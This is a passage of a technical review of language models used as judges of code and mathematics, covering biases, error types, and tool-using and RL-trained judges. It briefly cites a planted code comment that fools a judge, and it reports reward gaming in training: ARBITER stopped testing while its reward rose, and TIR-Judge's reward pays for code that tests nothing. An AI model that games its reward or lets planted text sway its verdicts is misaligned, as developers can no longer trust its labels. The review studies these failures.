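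| Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes | 79.2% | 83.3% | 77.3% | 79.9% |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 76.9% | 78.2% | 74.1% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 71.2% | 71.5% | 54.1% | 65.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.2% | 59.1% |
| Self-Taught-70B | No | 57.4% | 59.9% | 51.7% | 56.4% |

All the judges that write out a long analysis before answering averaged above 62%. All the others averaged below 60%, including models trained specifically as judges. One of these, Self-Taught-70B, scored lower than the general-purpose Qwen3-8B, which has about a ninth as many parameters.

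The reasoning models are mostly newer too, so this comparison alone can't show that reasoning caused the improvement. A cleaner comparison is between R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, and three judges made by training it further. The original model averaged 64.7%. Further training on solving problems raised the average, to 73.9% with mathematics and then code and to 66.0% with code alone, while training it to judge lowered the average to 63.1%.

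Changing the order of the answers moved some judges' accuracy by up to 14%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more accurate on all three tasks when the correct answer came second. Qwen3-32B favored the first position in code generation and the second in code repair. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy varied least.

The model that wrote the code mattered even more. Given only the code, twelve judges averaged 79% accuracy on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 69% on those by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 62% on those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. As a judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90% on Claude's programs but 73% on its own. This is partly because a problem enters the benchmark only if the attempts include both a success and a failure, so a stronger writer's pairs come from harder problems. Similarly, a developer collecting labels to train a strong model needs a judge for the problems that model sometimes fails, and a judge's accuracy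 on an older model's answers will overstate its accuracy on those pairs.

Jiang and colleagues also removed the comments from the code. Average accuracy fell from 70.3% to 69.3%, a small drop that they call significant. Ten of the twelve judges got worse, while Claude Sonnet 4 and one other got better. Judges did best, at 71.4%, when they saw the whole response, including any explanation around the code. So comments and explanations can help a judge when they accurately describe what the code is meant to do. This is compatible with Moon and colleagues' finding that a planted comment can make a judge accept a faulty program.

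When Qwen3-32B scored each program separately, it gave both programs the same score in 49% of pairs, ranked the correct one higher in 39%, and ranked the wrong one higher in 11%. Breaking the ties at random would make it 64% accurate, compared with 75% when it saw both programs together.

Jiang and colleagues rated a pair's difficulty by how many strong judges got it wrong, so scores on the benchmark's Hard subset are low by construction. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 62% on Hard code generation is therefore weak evidence of how well judges do on hard programming problems. All the scores date from mid-2025, and current models would probably do better.

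### Why judges reject correct code

In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to judge individual functions as correct or wrong, whereas a pairwise judge only has to pick the better of two programs. They compared the verdicts with test results on 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions, some written by people and some by models. They first dropped every problem whose reference solution failed the tests or whose tests passed an empty or dummy function.

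GPT-4-turbo was the best judge, but not a good one. In Java it accepted 72% of the functions that passed the tests and 50% of those that failed. In Python it accepted 46% and 35%, respectively. The previous section's formula for pairs also applies here, with $s$ and $w$ as the shares of correct and wrong code that the judge accepts. If a coin flip decides the pairs in which both functions get the same verdict, GPT-4-turbo would pick the right function in 61% of Java pairs and 55.5% of Python pairs.

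The researchers then read a sample of each model's mistakes. When a judge rejected correct code, the most common reason (33%) was that it invented a fault, either by criticizing a statement that was not in the function or by claiming the code missed a requirement that it met. In another 19%, it misread what a statement does. Less often, it objected to a helper function it couldn't see, or marked working code as wrong for being slow. When a judge accepted faulty code, it had usually overlooked a bug (37%) or lacked information about the surrounding project (32%). In 27% of cases, the task description was ambiguous.

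Running the code can expose some of these errors, such as an invented fault or a missed bug, but it can't settle what an ambiguous description means or stop a judge from counting slow code as incorrect.

GPT-4-turbo's verdicts also depended on how the code was written. The researchers took functions that it had correctly accepted and rewrote them without changing what they do, such as by renaming a variable or changing the type of loop. It then rejected 21% of the rewritten Java functions and 36% of the Python ones. It also accepted only 53% of the human-written Java solutions, compared with 72% of all passing Java functions. Crupi and colleagues suggest that human code looks less natural to a model. Another possible reason is that models' correct solutions are more often to easier problems.

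These models are now several generations old, but even a newer judge may do badly if it has no room to reason. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026), a judge from the Qwen2.5 family that had to give its verdict without reasoning accepted programs that don't parse and so can't run.

### Do wrong labels matter for rankings?

Even with these error rates, a judge's labels may still rank models accurately. Remeli and Hardt (ICML, 2026) tested this in *Correct Looks Better* on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and grade-school mathematics. The judge, a small open model called gpt-oss-20b, compared pairs of answers without seeing the correct one. They fitted the Bradley-Terry formula to its choices to rank 10 to 27 models, then compared that ranking with the models' ranking by accuracy.

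On four of the benchmarks, the two rankings disagreed on the order of only 6% to 9% of model pairs. On the fifth, SimpleQA, they disagreed on 20% of pairs, although the judge could answer only 4.9% of the questions. When the judge instead marked each SimpleQA answer as right or wrong, the disagreement rose to 38% of pairs.

A judge can rank two models correctly even if it mislabels more than a third of the pairs in which exactly one answer is right. Suppose model X answers 70% of questions correctly and model Y 60%, independently of each other. Only X is right on 28% of questions, only Y on 18%, and on the other 54% both are right or both are wrong. Suppose also that the judge picks the correct answer in 65% of the pairs where exactly one is right, and guesses on the rest. X then wins 51.5% of the comparisons, so with enough questions it ranks first.

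The calculation assumes that the judge's errors favor neither model. Remeli and Hardt found that correcting for length, formatting and self-preference changed their rankings only slightly. But presentation did affect the judge when both answers were right or both were wrong, as in about 58% of their pairs. In such pairs, making one answer repeat itself after its conclusion lowered the chance that OpenAI's o3 preferred it from 65% to 29%. Repetition made no clear difference when exactly one answer was correct.

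This supports using unaided judges to rank models on questions like these. It is much weaker evidence about preference labels for training, where each label counts individually. The researchers also did not test code or models trained to win such comparisons.

### Will better reasoning make tools unnecessary?

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the first premise. Six current models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewed 1,036 short Python and Java programs without running them. They accepted only 1.0% of the faulty programs and rejected 10.6% of the correct ones.

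Wrong labels accounted for most of even that 10.6%. Farrag had already checked the labels against the strongest public tests, but when he searched for counterexamples, he found that 79 of the 424 programs labeled correct were defective. With corrected labels, the judges rejected 3.7% of correct programs. The true rate may be slightly higher, because he searched mainly among programs the judges had rejected. The pair formula gives 94% accuracy with the original rates and 98% with the corrected ones.

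Farrag also gave the judges execution results, which were the outputs of the examples printed in each task. In this test the judges had to explain any fault and propose a fix, which makes them reject more code. The execution results lowered false rejections by 1.5 points. With corrected labels, the reduction was 0.4 points and not statistically significant. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger judge, rejected 3.8% of correct programs without the execution results and slightly more with them, though a software change partway through makes that comparison less reliable.

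This evidence had little room to improve the judges' accuracy because they already caught almost every faulty program. Their disagreements with the labels often involved inputs that the printed examples didn't cover, such as negative numbers, repeated values or very large integers. Complete test results may be more useful. In a study of coding agents' patches cited by Farrag, five of six judges rejected fewer acceptable patches when given official test results, and two of them then judged every patch correctly.

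The programs were also easy to judge because they were short, self-contained functions, and someone had planted the bugs in the faulty ones. Planted bugs seem easier to find than the mistakes models make themselves. In the study by Crupi and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo rejected at least 88% of functions with a planted bug, although the bugs were planted in functions it had already judged correctly. It accepted half of the Java functions that failed their tests without a planted bug. Unfamiliar languages may also be harder. In another study that Farrag cites, twelve current models reviewed hardware designs written in Verilog. They missed few bugs, but the share of correct designs they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%.

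For short functions, a good current judge may gain almost nothing from seeing the code run on a few examples. The case for tools is stronger for contest problems and larger programs, where a strong model's mistakes are subtle and tracing the code by hand takes a long time. On contest problems, the best judge in 2025 was wrong on about one pair in five. Today's models probably make fewer errors, but Farrag's results can't show how many fewer because they cover easier code.

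## Judges prompted to run code

The simplest way to give a judge execution results is to connect an existing model to a code interpreter and tell it to check the answers before choosing. Findeis and colleagues compared judges set up this way with ordinary judges on code and mathematics. The tools raised accuracy by 40 points on one set of pairs and lowered it by up to 9 points on another. Much of that difference comes from how they built the pairs and how accurate the ordinary judges already were.

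### Three steps and a fallback

The system starts with a domain check, in which a language model reads each answer separately and records on a short form whether the text might benefit from running code and whether it contains mathematics worth checking carefully. Each yes switches on a tool. A third tool checks factual claims by searching the web. If no tool looks useful for either answer, the system sends the pair to a fallback, which is an ordinary judge. If a tool looks useful for only one answer, the system chooses between the tools and the fallback by coin flip.

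Next, the chosen tool runs on each answer. The code tool is OpenAI's code interpreter, which lets a model write and run programs in an isolated environment. Its prompt instructs the model to act as a coding expert, decide whether a student's code is correct, and think of tests. The mathematics tool uses the same interpreter, but its prompt instructs the model to act as a tutor and validate an answer by writing code. Findeis and colleagues wrote the mathematics prompt because the ordinary code tool did poorly on mathematics in early trials.

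In the last step, a model receives the question, both answers and the tools' output. It then writes a short justification and picks a winner, with no option to declare a tie.

The system has no official tests or reference answer, so its signal comes from a computation the judge sets up itself. The code interpreter may write and run several tests, but only its final conclusion goes into the last prompt. If the model misreads the problem while testing, that prompt presents the misreading as a finding and omits the raw output that might have exposed it.

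The tool also checks the two answers in separate runs, and nothing requires it to use the same inputs for both. With the two functions that look for the second-largest number, the tool might test the faulty answer A only on lists of positive numbers, test B on those lists and on −5, −2, −9, and report that both are correct. The last step would then choose by reading the answers, and would probably choose A for its documentation. Running A on the three negative numbers too would have exposed the difference.

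This procedure requires at least five model calls per pair instead of one: two domain checks, two tool runs and a decision. Each tool run can involve several rounds of writing and running code.

### Large gains, no gain and a loss

Findeis and colleagues compared their system with four ordinary judges. Two used a minimal prompt that asks for the better text, one with GPT-3.5-Turbo and one with GPT-4o. The other two came from the popular benchmarks AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard. The AlpacaEval 2.0 judge runs on GPT-4-Turbo. The ArenaHard judge, which ran on GPT-4o in this comparison, writes its own answer before comparing the two texts. Each of the four judges also served as the fallback in one version of the system.

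RewardBench's coding pairs were too easy to show much improvement, so the researchers built harder ones from APPS, a collection of programming problems with tests. They took the 310 competition-level problems that came with a solution and had GPT-4 write programs for each problem until one failed. Each pair consists of the existing solution and GPT-4's failing program.

For mathematics, they took the 116 problems that GPT-4o got wrong in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and paired each reference answer with GPT-4o's wrong one. They also used RewardMATH, a benchmark of 483 problems with one correct solution and nine incorrect ones each, and paired each correct solution with one of the nine incorrect ones, chosen at random.

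| Pairs | Judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS (hard code) | GPT-3.5-Turbo, minimal prompt | 31% | 71% |
| APPS (hard code) | GPT-4o, ArenaHard prompt | 38% | 72% |
| RewardMATH | GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 75.4% | 92.8% |
| RewardMATH | GPT-4o, ArenaHard prompt | 87.9% | 92.6% |
| GSM8K (hard word problems) | GPT-4o, ArenaHard prompt | Better than every tool version | About 56% |
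| HumanEval (easy code) | All four judges | Above 97% for the GPT-4 models | Up to 9 points lower |

The table has fewer independent results than it appears to. To save money, the researchers ran the tool steps once and reused their outputs with each fallback. On APPS, the system used the fallback for only 0.2% of pairs, so changing the fallback hardly changes the score. On RewardMATH, the two versions with tools differ by one pair, with 448 correct versus 447.

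The GSM8K result is also weak because the set has only 116 pairs. At that size, a score of 56% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so it is compatible with guessing. The researchers did establish that tools don't automatically beat a good prompt. The RewardMATH results support this. Replacing the minimal prompt with the ArenaHard prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 12.5 points without running any code, and tools then added 4.6. A developer who compared the tools only with the minimal prompt would wrongly attribute the whole gain of about 17 points to them.

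The loss on HumanEval, a set of short functions, is mostly arithmetic. Let $p$ be the unaided judge's accuracy, $f$ the share of its wrong labels that the tools fix, and $d$ the share of its right labels that they spoil. The change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = (1 - p)f - pd$$

Suppose that tools fix 40% of wrong labels and spoil 5% of right ones. A judge that starts at 31% accuracy gains 26 points, one that starts at 70% gains 8.5, and one that starts at 97% loses almost 4. To break even at 97%, the tools must be about 32 times as likely to fix a wrong label as to spoil a right one. The real rates will vary with the problems, but a near-perfect judge can gain only a few points and could lose many more.

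Findeis and colleagues suggest that noise from the code interpreter made some labels wrong. Another possible cause is that the HumanEval pairs cover several programming languages, while OpenAI's interpreter runs Python.

### How the pairs shaped the results

On APPS, the four unaided judges chose the correct program in only 26% to 42% of pairs. A judge that couldn't tell which program worked would score about 50%, so something must have pulled these judges toward the wrong one. The researchers point to slight differences in style and to self-preference bias, since GPT-4 wrote every wrong program and three of the four judges ran on closely related models. In the pair they print, the existing, correct solution begins by redefining Python's input function, a speed trick common in programming contests, while GPT-4's program just reads its input.

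The 40-point gain came partly from tools helping the judge tell which program works, and partly from tools overriding a preference that happened to favor the wrong program in every pair. Compared with random guessing, the system's 72% is a gain of 22 points. If GPT-4 had written the correct programs and people the wrong ones, the same preference would have helped the unaided judges. They would have scored 58% to 74% if they had gone purely by style, and tools might have looked nearly useless. Pairs in which one model wrote both programs, as in JudgeBench, avoid most of this problem.

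The preference may also explain some of the remaining errors. Suppose the tools settled 55% of the pairs, always correctly, and the last step had the same 38% accuracy on the rest as the unaided ArenaHard judge. The total would be 72%, which is the observed figure. Other combinations could produce the same total, but this one shows how a decent check can leave many wrong labels if the judge relies on style for the pairs the check doesn't settle.

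APPS suits tools for another reason. Its problem statements include example inputs with the required outputs, so a tool can catch any program that fails an example without having to work out the expected outputs itself. GPT-4 was weak at competition problems, and its programs may often have failed these examples. Today's models make subtler mistakes, which the examples are less likely to expose.

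The GSM8K word problems come with no examples to run, so the tool has to compute the answer itself. The researchers had kept only problems that GPT-4o couldn't solve, so a judge built on GPT-4o was checking answers to problems that the same model had already got wrong, and one of the two answers was GPT-4o's own wrong answer.

One of their pairs shows why Python doesn't help much with this. Carlos pays $90 to plant a lemon tree. Each year he sells seven lemons at $1.50 each and spends $3 on water and food for the tree. The question is how many years it will take before he starts earning money. In both answers, the yearly profit is $7.50, and dividing 90 by 7.5 gives 12. GPT-4o answers 12, but in the reference he only breaks even after year 12 and starts earning in year 13. A program that repeats the division will confirm GPT-4o's answer, because running code can only correct the arithmetic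 and the error is in reading the question.

Selecting problems that a strong model fails also tends to select problems with wrong reference answers, because a correct answer to such a problem is marked as a failure. Findeis and colleagues checked their set against publicly reported GSM8K errors and found two incorrect references. In both cases, their system had consistently preferred the answer that was actually correct. They solved the remaining problems by hand and found no other errors. Correcting the two references would change the scores by less than two points.

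RewardMATH is better evidence on mathematics. The researchers used the whole benchmark instead of selecting GPT-4o's failures, and the unaided judges scored well above chance. When a model can usually solve the problem, running code helps it find mistakes in someone else's solution. Even the ArenaHard judge, which already solves the problem in text, made 38% fewer errors with tools. However, the scores with tools come from a single run, while the unaided scores are averages of five.

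### Tools without the surrounding steps

Findeis and colleagues tested whether tools alone are enough, without the domain check and separate tool runs. They gave GPT-4o the code interpreter and web search through OpenAI's standard interface, with the ordinary minimal and ArenaHard prompts. Accuracy stayed about the same or fell on all four datasets they tried, including APPS. With the ArenaHard prompt, GPT-4o also often failed to follow the required output format once it had tools, which left many pairs without a usable label.

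The gain on APPS therefore depended on a procedure for prompting the model to check each answer and giving it the findings. Earlier versions of the system left more decisions to the model, and the researchers found those versions too unreliable. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar problem with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which sometimes made so many tool calls that it hit the turn limit before finishing.

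Findeis and colleagues also read 30 cases in which the system used a tool and still chose wrongly. In nine, it used the wrong tool. For example, it fact-checked two replies to a dangerous request and chose the more accurate one, when the right choice was the refusal. In 18 cases, the ordinary judge was wrong too, so the tool had failed to fix an existing weakness. Six cases belong to both groups, and the remaining nine had various causes.

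All 30 cases come from chat and safety questions in RewardBench, where the tools were of little use. The system correctly used the fallback for 74% of such pairs, which kept the loss in accuracy to about two points or less. But the 30 cases don't explain why the system mislabeled 28% of the APPS pairs.

### Newer models with tools

GPT-4o is now several generations old, and developers have since trained models extensively to use tools. Two benchmarks from 2026 compare newer models as judges with and without tools. In both, the judge decides whether an agent or a person completed a computer task, so the results are indirect evidence about judging preference pairs in code and mathematics.

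For *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) had people record themselves doing long tasks in office and design software, working from pairs of closely related instructions, such as two versions of a logo with different shapes. Matching a recording with the other instruction in its pair gives a believable example of a failed task. The judge gets an instruction and a recording, and decides whether the recording fulfills the instruction. In the direct condition, it gets the recording as a fixed series of screenshots and actions in a single prompt. With tools, it works inside a coding agent such as OpenAI's Codex and chooses which screenshots to open.

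The scores below are for the 528 hardest items. They are balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, so a judge that always gives the same verdict gets 50%.

| Judge | Direct | With tools | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 80.9% | +12.3 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 46.5% | 49.4% | +2.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.5% | 69.2% | +2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 77.7% | +0.3 |
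| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 53.6% | 52.1% | −1.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 69.5% | 64.6% | −4.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6% | 70.4% | −7.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1% | 46.8% | −13.3 |

With tools, four of the eight models improved and four got worse. GPT-5.5 accepted more successes and rejected more failures. Qwen 3.6 27B rejected slightly more failures but accepted only 75% of the successes, down from 94%. Three of the four models that got worse are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so a developer who wants a cheap judge can't assume that tools will improve it as they improved GPT-5.5.

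The comparison changes more than the tools, because a coding agent also manages what stays in the model's context. But the choice of agent doesn't seem to explain the reversal. When Lù and colleagues swapped Codex and OpenCode, another agent, GPT-5.5's score changed by 3.7 points and Qwen's by 1.2, and GPT-5.5 stayed ahead.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found more consistent gains with *AJ-Bench*, a benchmark of 516 records of AI agents searching the web, changing files and databases, or editing office documents. For the file, database and office tasks, the researchers replay the agent's actions to restore the computer to the state the agent left it in. A judge with tools can then inspect that state, for instance by querying the database, instead of trusting the agent's account of what it changed.

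The judges' score is F1, which combines the share of accepted runs that really succeeded with the share of successful runs that the judge accepted. Tools raised the F1 of GPT-5-mini from 59.0 to 72.4 and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64.5 to 77.3, gains of about 13 points each. Both models improved in all seven categories, most on PowerPoint and least on Postgres databases. Both models' scores without tools were poor, because a judge that accepted every run would score 67 if half of the runs had succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, higher than GPT-5-mini with them.

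More reasoning did not reliably help these judges. GPT-5-mini did best at medium reasoning effort and worse at high, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about the same with its reasoning mode on or off. Raising the limit on rounds of tool use did help, especially when the limit was low.

The results probably differ because the tools give access to different things. In AgentHorizon, the judge with tools searches the same recording that the direct judge already has, so tools can help only by focusing its attention, and the judge may overlook the one screenshot that matters. In AJ-Bench, tools provide evidence that the record doesn't contain. Running code is more like AJ-Bench, because a program's output isn't in its text. But Shi and colleagues' main comparison includes only two models with tools, so the consistent gains may partly reflect which models they chose.

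### Back to code

The newer evidence on judging code is patchier. You et al. tested VerifiAgent, a prompted system that picks a tool by the type of reasoning it has to check, with the small model Qwen3-8B. On RM-Bench, where guessing gives 50%, it scored 80% on mathematics and 46% on code. A system that uses the same model but splits the checking among several prompts scored 68% and 52%. On JudgeBench, VerifiAgent did worse than that system on both subjects. You et al. give no score for Qwen3-8B as an ordinary judge, so the effect of the tools alone is unknown.

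*WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared judges on 654 pairs of web pages that experts had also compared. An agent that clicked through each page and scored it separately agreed with the experts 60.6% of the time. GPT-4.1 reached 70.3% from the code and screenshots, but it saw both pages together. When it scored pages separately, as the agent did, it reached 60.9%, so operating the pages made almost no difference. One cause was that the agents sometimes failed to operate a working feature and then counted it as missing. A judge that runs code can make the same mistake if its own setup fails.

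Tools may help judges partly by letting them read more, not only by letting them run code. In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 predicted whether patches would pass their tests. It was right 93% of the time when it could explore the project's files without running them, compared with 80% to 87% for judges that answered in a single call. Execution made a larger difference in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026), where GPT-5.2 judged security with 88% accuracy from records of what programs did when attacked, and with 61% from source code. But judging from a record is an easier task, because the judge only has to decide whether one run broke a rule, while judging from source code requires it to consider every possible run.

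The latest test has no condition without tools, but it shows how much a strong judge can miss even when it can run code. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 review 90 patches to Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed the official SWE-bench Verified tests, but stricter tests and a manual check of the labels found that 55 were wrong. The models could read the project and write and run their own tests. They worked at three effort settings, which control how much a model does before it answers.

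Every model accepted fewer wrong patches at high effort than at low. The share fell from 78% to 51% for Haiku and from 67% to 45% for Opus, the lowest of any setting. Across all nine combinations of model and effort, the reviewers accepted 59% of the wrong patches and rejected 9% of the correct ones. By the formula for pairs, reviewers with these error rates would pick the correct patch about 66% of the time.

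These patches are a deliberately hard sample, since each wrong one had already passed a set of tests. The labels of 32 of the 55 wrong patches are also open to dispute, because the problem report may not require the behavior that the stricter test checks. A reviewer who accepted one of those patches may have been right. Still, the contrast with Farrag's short programs is large. Reviewers who ran nothing accepted only 1% of the faulty programs.

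## Judges trained to run code

A code interpreter does little for a judge that runs the wrong tests or misinterprets the results. Developers can train the judge to avoid these mistakes by having it judge many answers whose correctness they already know and reinforcing the attempts that reach the right verdict. An early system trained this way, from 2023, had a large reported gain that did not carry over to other benchmarks.

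### Themis

*Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2023) introduces Themis, a reward model that can call tools before it scores an answer. Themis is built on Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model. For each answer, it first reasons in writing about whether it needs a tool. If it does, it calls one and reads the result. It then writes a rationale and outputs a score. The seven tools include a calculator, a code interpreter, a translator and Google search. GPT-4 wrote the tool calls and rationales that Themis learned to imitate, as well as many of the wrong answers in the training data.

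On 1,469 test pairs made the same way as the training data, Themis chose the right answer 93.3% of the time, compared with 75.6% for a Vicuna-7B reward model without tools. The paper's headline gain of 17.7% is the difference between these two scores in percentage points.

The published percentages imply that about two-thirds of that gain came from 300 translation pairs rather than from code or mathematics. Without tools, the model picked the right translation only 34% of the time, well below chance. Tools raised accuracy from 88% to 99% on code pairs and from 94% to 98% on arithmetic pairs. A small 2023 model without a calculator probably got 94% of arithmetic pairs right by recognizing wrong answers from something other than the arithmetic.

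Themis did much worse on other data. Li and colleagues tried it on 150 pairs from a public set of human preferences, and it scored 55%, which is indistinguishable from guessing on so few pairs. When You and colleagues later ran the released code, Themis scored 52.0% on RewardBench, 50.2% on RM-Bench and 51.1% on JudgeBench. It seems to have learned the patterns of its own dataset and little about judging in general.

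### How TIR-Judge learns

TIR-Judge, the system in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, learns mainly by trial and error. Researchers at Emory University and Google built it from two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B.

Like other judges that call tools, it works in a loop. In each round it writes reasoning and a Python script, then reads the script's output. It gives its verdict after at most three scripts. If a script crashes, the judge receives only the last line of the error message.

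In one of the researchers' examples, the task is to write a letter to a friend entirely in capitals, using the letter O at least 40 times. TIR-Judge wrote a few lines of Python to count the Os and check the capitals. Answer A had 58 Os and was all in capitals, while answer B had 60 but contained lowercase letters, so TIR-Judge chose A. The untrained Qwen3-8B counted by writing out the phrases one at a time. It counted 23 Os in A and 20 in B, judged that both answers failed, and chose B for having more Os, although it had counted fewer.

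The training set has about 26,000 examples, 55% of them mathematics or code. The rest cover general reasoning, precise instructions like the one above, helpfulness and safety. Some labels come from people. For most of the mathematics, open models wrote the answers and a program compared their final results with known solutions. The judge compares two answers in nearly half of the examples, scores answers separately in nearly half, and picks the best of a longer list in a few.

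Each attempt at an example earns the reward

$$R = R_c \times \left(0.1 + 0.9 \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{format and tool use are both valid}]\right)$$

where $R_c$ is 1 if the judge prefers the right answer and 0 otherwise, and the bracketed term is 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. A wrong verdict therefore earns nothing, however good the code. A right verdict earns 1 if everything is valid and only 0.1 if, say, a script crashed. Valid tool use means at most three scripts, all free of errors. For safety and general chat, the format counts as valid only if the judge runs no code at all, which discourages it from using the interpreter where there is nothing to compute.

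Training samples eight attempts at each example. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose two attempts earn 1, two earn 0.1 and four earn 0. The mean is 0.275, and the three advantages are about 1.7, −0.4 and −0.7. The attempts that earned 0.1 reached the right verdict with a broken script, but they become less likely because their reward is below the mean.

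This reward doesn't depend on whether the code tested anything relevant. A judge that runs a script to print the number 1 and then guesses correctly gets the same reward as one that runs a decisive test.

The researchers alternated this reinforcement learning with filtering:

1. They trained the original model by reinforcement learning.
2. The trained model made four attempts at each example. They kept only attempts with a right verdict, valid format and working code, and at most one per example, favoring short answers and few tool calls.
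3. They trained a fresh copy of the original model to imitate the attempts they had kept.
4. They trained that copy by reinforcement learning, then repeated the process from step 2.

They call the result TIR-Judge-Zero because it is trained without any output from a stronger model. Another version, TIR-Judge-Distill, is first trained to imitate about 10,000 successful attempts by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both are cheap to train, at roughly $690 for the 8B Zero judge and $340 for the 8B Distill judge.

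### Training compared with prompting

The researchers gave the same interpreter to the untrained Qwen3 models, with a prompt that explained how to use it, and also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with Google's code execution service. All the scores below are for tasks in which the judge compares two answers. The MATH and MBPP-Plus columns show scores on the mathematics and code parts of PPE Correctness.

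| Judge | PPE Correctness | MATH | MBPP-Plus | CodeJudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no tools | 65.5% | 80.2% | 57.8% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted to use tools | 65.7% | 85.2% | 54.3% | 54.9% |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | 75.7% | 94.0% | 68.8% | 69.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no tools | 74.8% | 85.5% | 86.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to use tools | 78.0% | 87.5% | 85.2% | 66.3% |

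Prompted tools helped both models with mathematics but not with code. Qwen3-8B lost six points on CodeJudgeBench. Gemini's score hardly changed there, but it fell from 80.0% to 69.5% on RM-Bench's code pairs. Findeis and colleagues found the opposite on APPS, where the unaided judges started below chance and so had much more to gain.

A likely reason is that a judge can check a calculation by repeating it in Python, but to check a program it has to invent inputs and work out the correct output for each one, and a mistake in either misleads it. Syntax errors in the judge's own code are probably too rare to account for most of a 14-point gap on CodeJudgeBench. The researchers found them in 5% of the untrained Qwen3-8B's code, compared with 1% of TIR-Judge-Zero's.

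The trained judge scores higher than its base model throughout the table, but most of its ten-point gain on PPE Correctness comes from subjects other than code. The benchmark averages five subjects, and 44% of the gain comes from the one that tests whether responses follow precise instructions, such as word counts. Accuracy there rose from 58% to 81%. Mathematics and code together contribute about as much. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the gain was only one point.

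Training raised the 4B model's score on CodeJudgeBench from 34.5% to 70.8%. Guessing would score 50%, so the untrained model probably scored low because many of its responses contained no usable verdict, rather than because it preferred the wrong program in two-thirds of pairs. If so, much of the gain came from training the model to finish its answers.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the tools, because TIR-Judge had both tools and training, while the prompted models had only tools. The researchers therefore trained other judges on the same data with code execution switched off. The judges with tools were consistently more accurate on reasoning and instruction following, but the text-only judges were slightly better on RM-Bench's chat and safety pairs. This comparison is the paper's best evidence that running code helped beyond what training alone provides.

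A larger judge can make up for not having tools, at least on code. RRM-32B, a text-only judge four times the size of TIR-Judge-Zero 8B, scored 76.3% on CodeJudgeBench, seven points higher than the smaller model. It was also ahead on MBPP-Plus and level on MATH, but it did far worse on precise instructions, scoring 60% to TIR-Judge's 81%. A larger model can often follow a program's logic by reading it, but counting letters is awkward for a language model of any size and trivial for Python.

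### Picking the best of several answers

The researchers also had TIR-Judge choose among answers, which is called best-of-N selection. Four models each wrote 16 answers to 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and the judge compared the answers in a knockout tournament. Two alternatives were a majority vote, which picks the most common final answer, and RRM-7B, a text-only judge of similar size. Each row below adds two models' results, so the maximum is 120.

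| Models writing the answers | One answer | Majority vote | RRM-7B | TIR-Judge-Zero 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5 32B | 17 | 25 | 38 | 52 |
| Qwen3 32B with thinking and an R1-distilled 8B model | 90 | 96 | 96 | 96 |

TIR-Judge tripled the number of problems solved for the two weaker writers, but for the two reasoning models it did exactly as well as counting votes, which needs no judge. The weaker writers had more room to improve, and the judge may have been better at these problems than they were.

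The benefit was steadier on coding tasks. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,139 programming tasks, three models averaged 32% with a single answer, 39% when RRM-7B chose among several answers, and 43% when TIR-Judge chose. Voting is a poor substitute for a judge here because correct programs rarely share the same text.

### Rewarding the verdict or the evidence

Deng and colleagues trained ARBITER to judge one program at a time, using 20,000 contest programs, 85% of them faulty. When they rewarded it only for correctly accepting or rejecting programs, it made fewer and fewer tests, and its average number of tool calls fell from 4.9 per program to less than one. Its reward kept rising, but its accuracy on a separate validation set stayed between 56% and 58%.

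The model had little reason to test anything, since rejecting every program would have been right 85% of the time. Always giving the same verdict works less well on pairs, because a judge that always picks the first answer is right only half the time if the order is random. This may be one reason TIR-Judge kept using its tools under a similar reward.

In the version that Deng and colleagues adopted, almost all the credit for rejecting a program depends on breaking it. Accepting a correct program earns 1. For a faulty program that compiles, the judge collects the reward in stages:

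| Achievement | Reward |
|---|---|
| It rejects the program | 0.05 |
| Its script for producing a test input runs | 0.05 |
| The input is legal | 0.10 |
| The program fails on the input | 0.75 |
| It names the right type of failure | 0.05 |

The new reward worked on the main test set, where two-thirds of the programs are faulty. ARBITER's average accuracy was 87.4%, compared with 71.4% for the base model with tools but no training.

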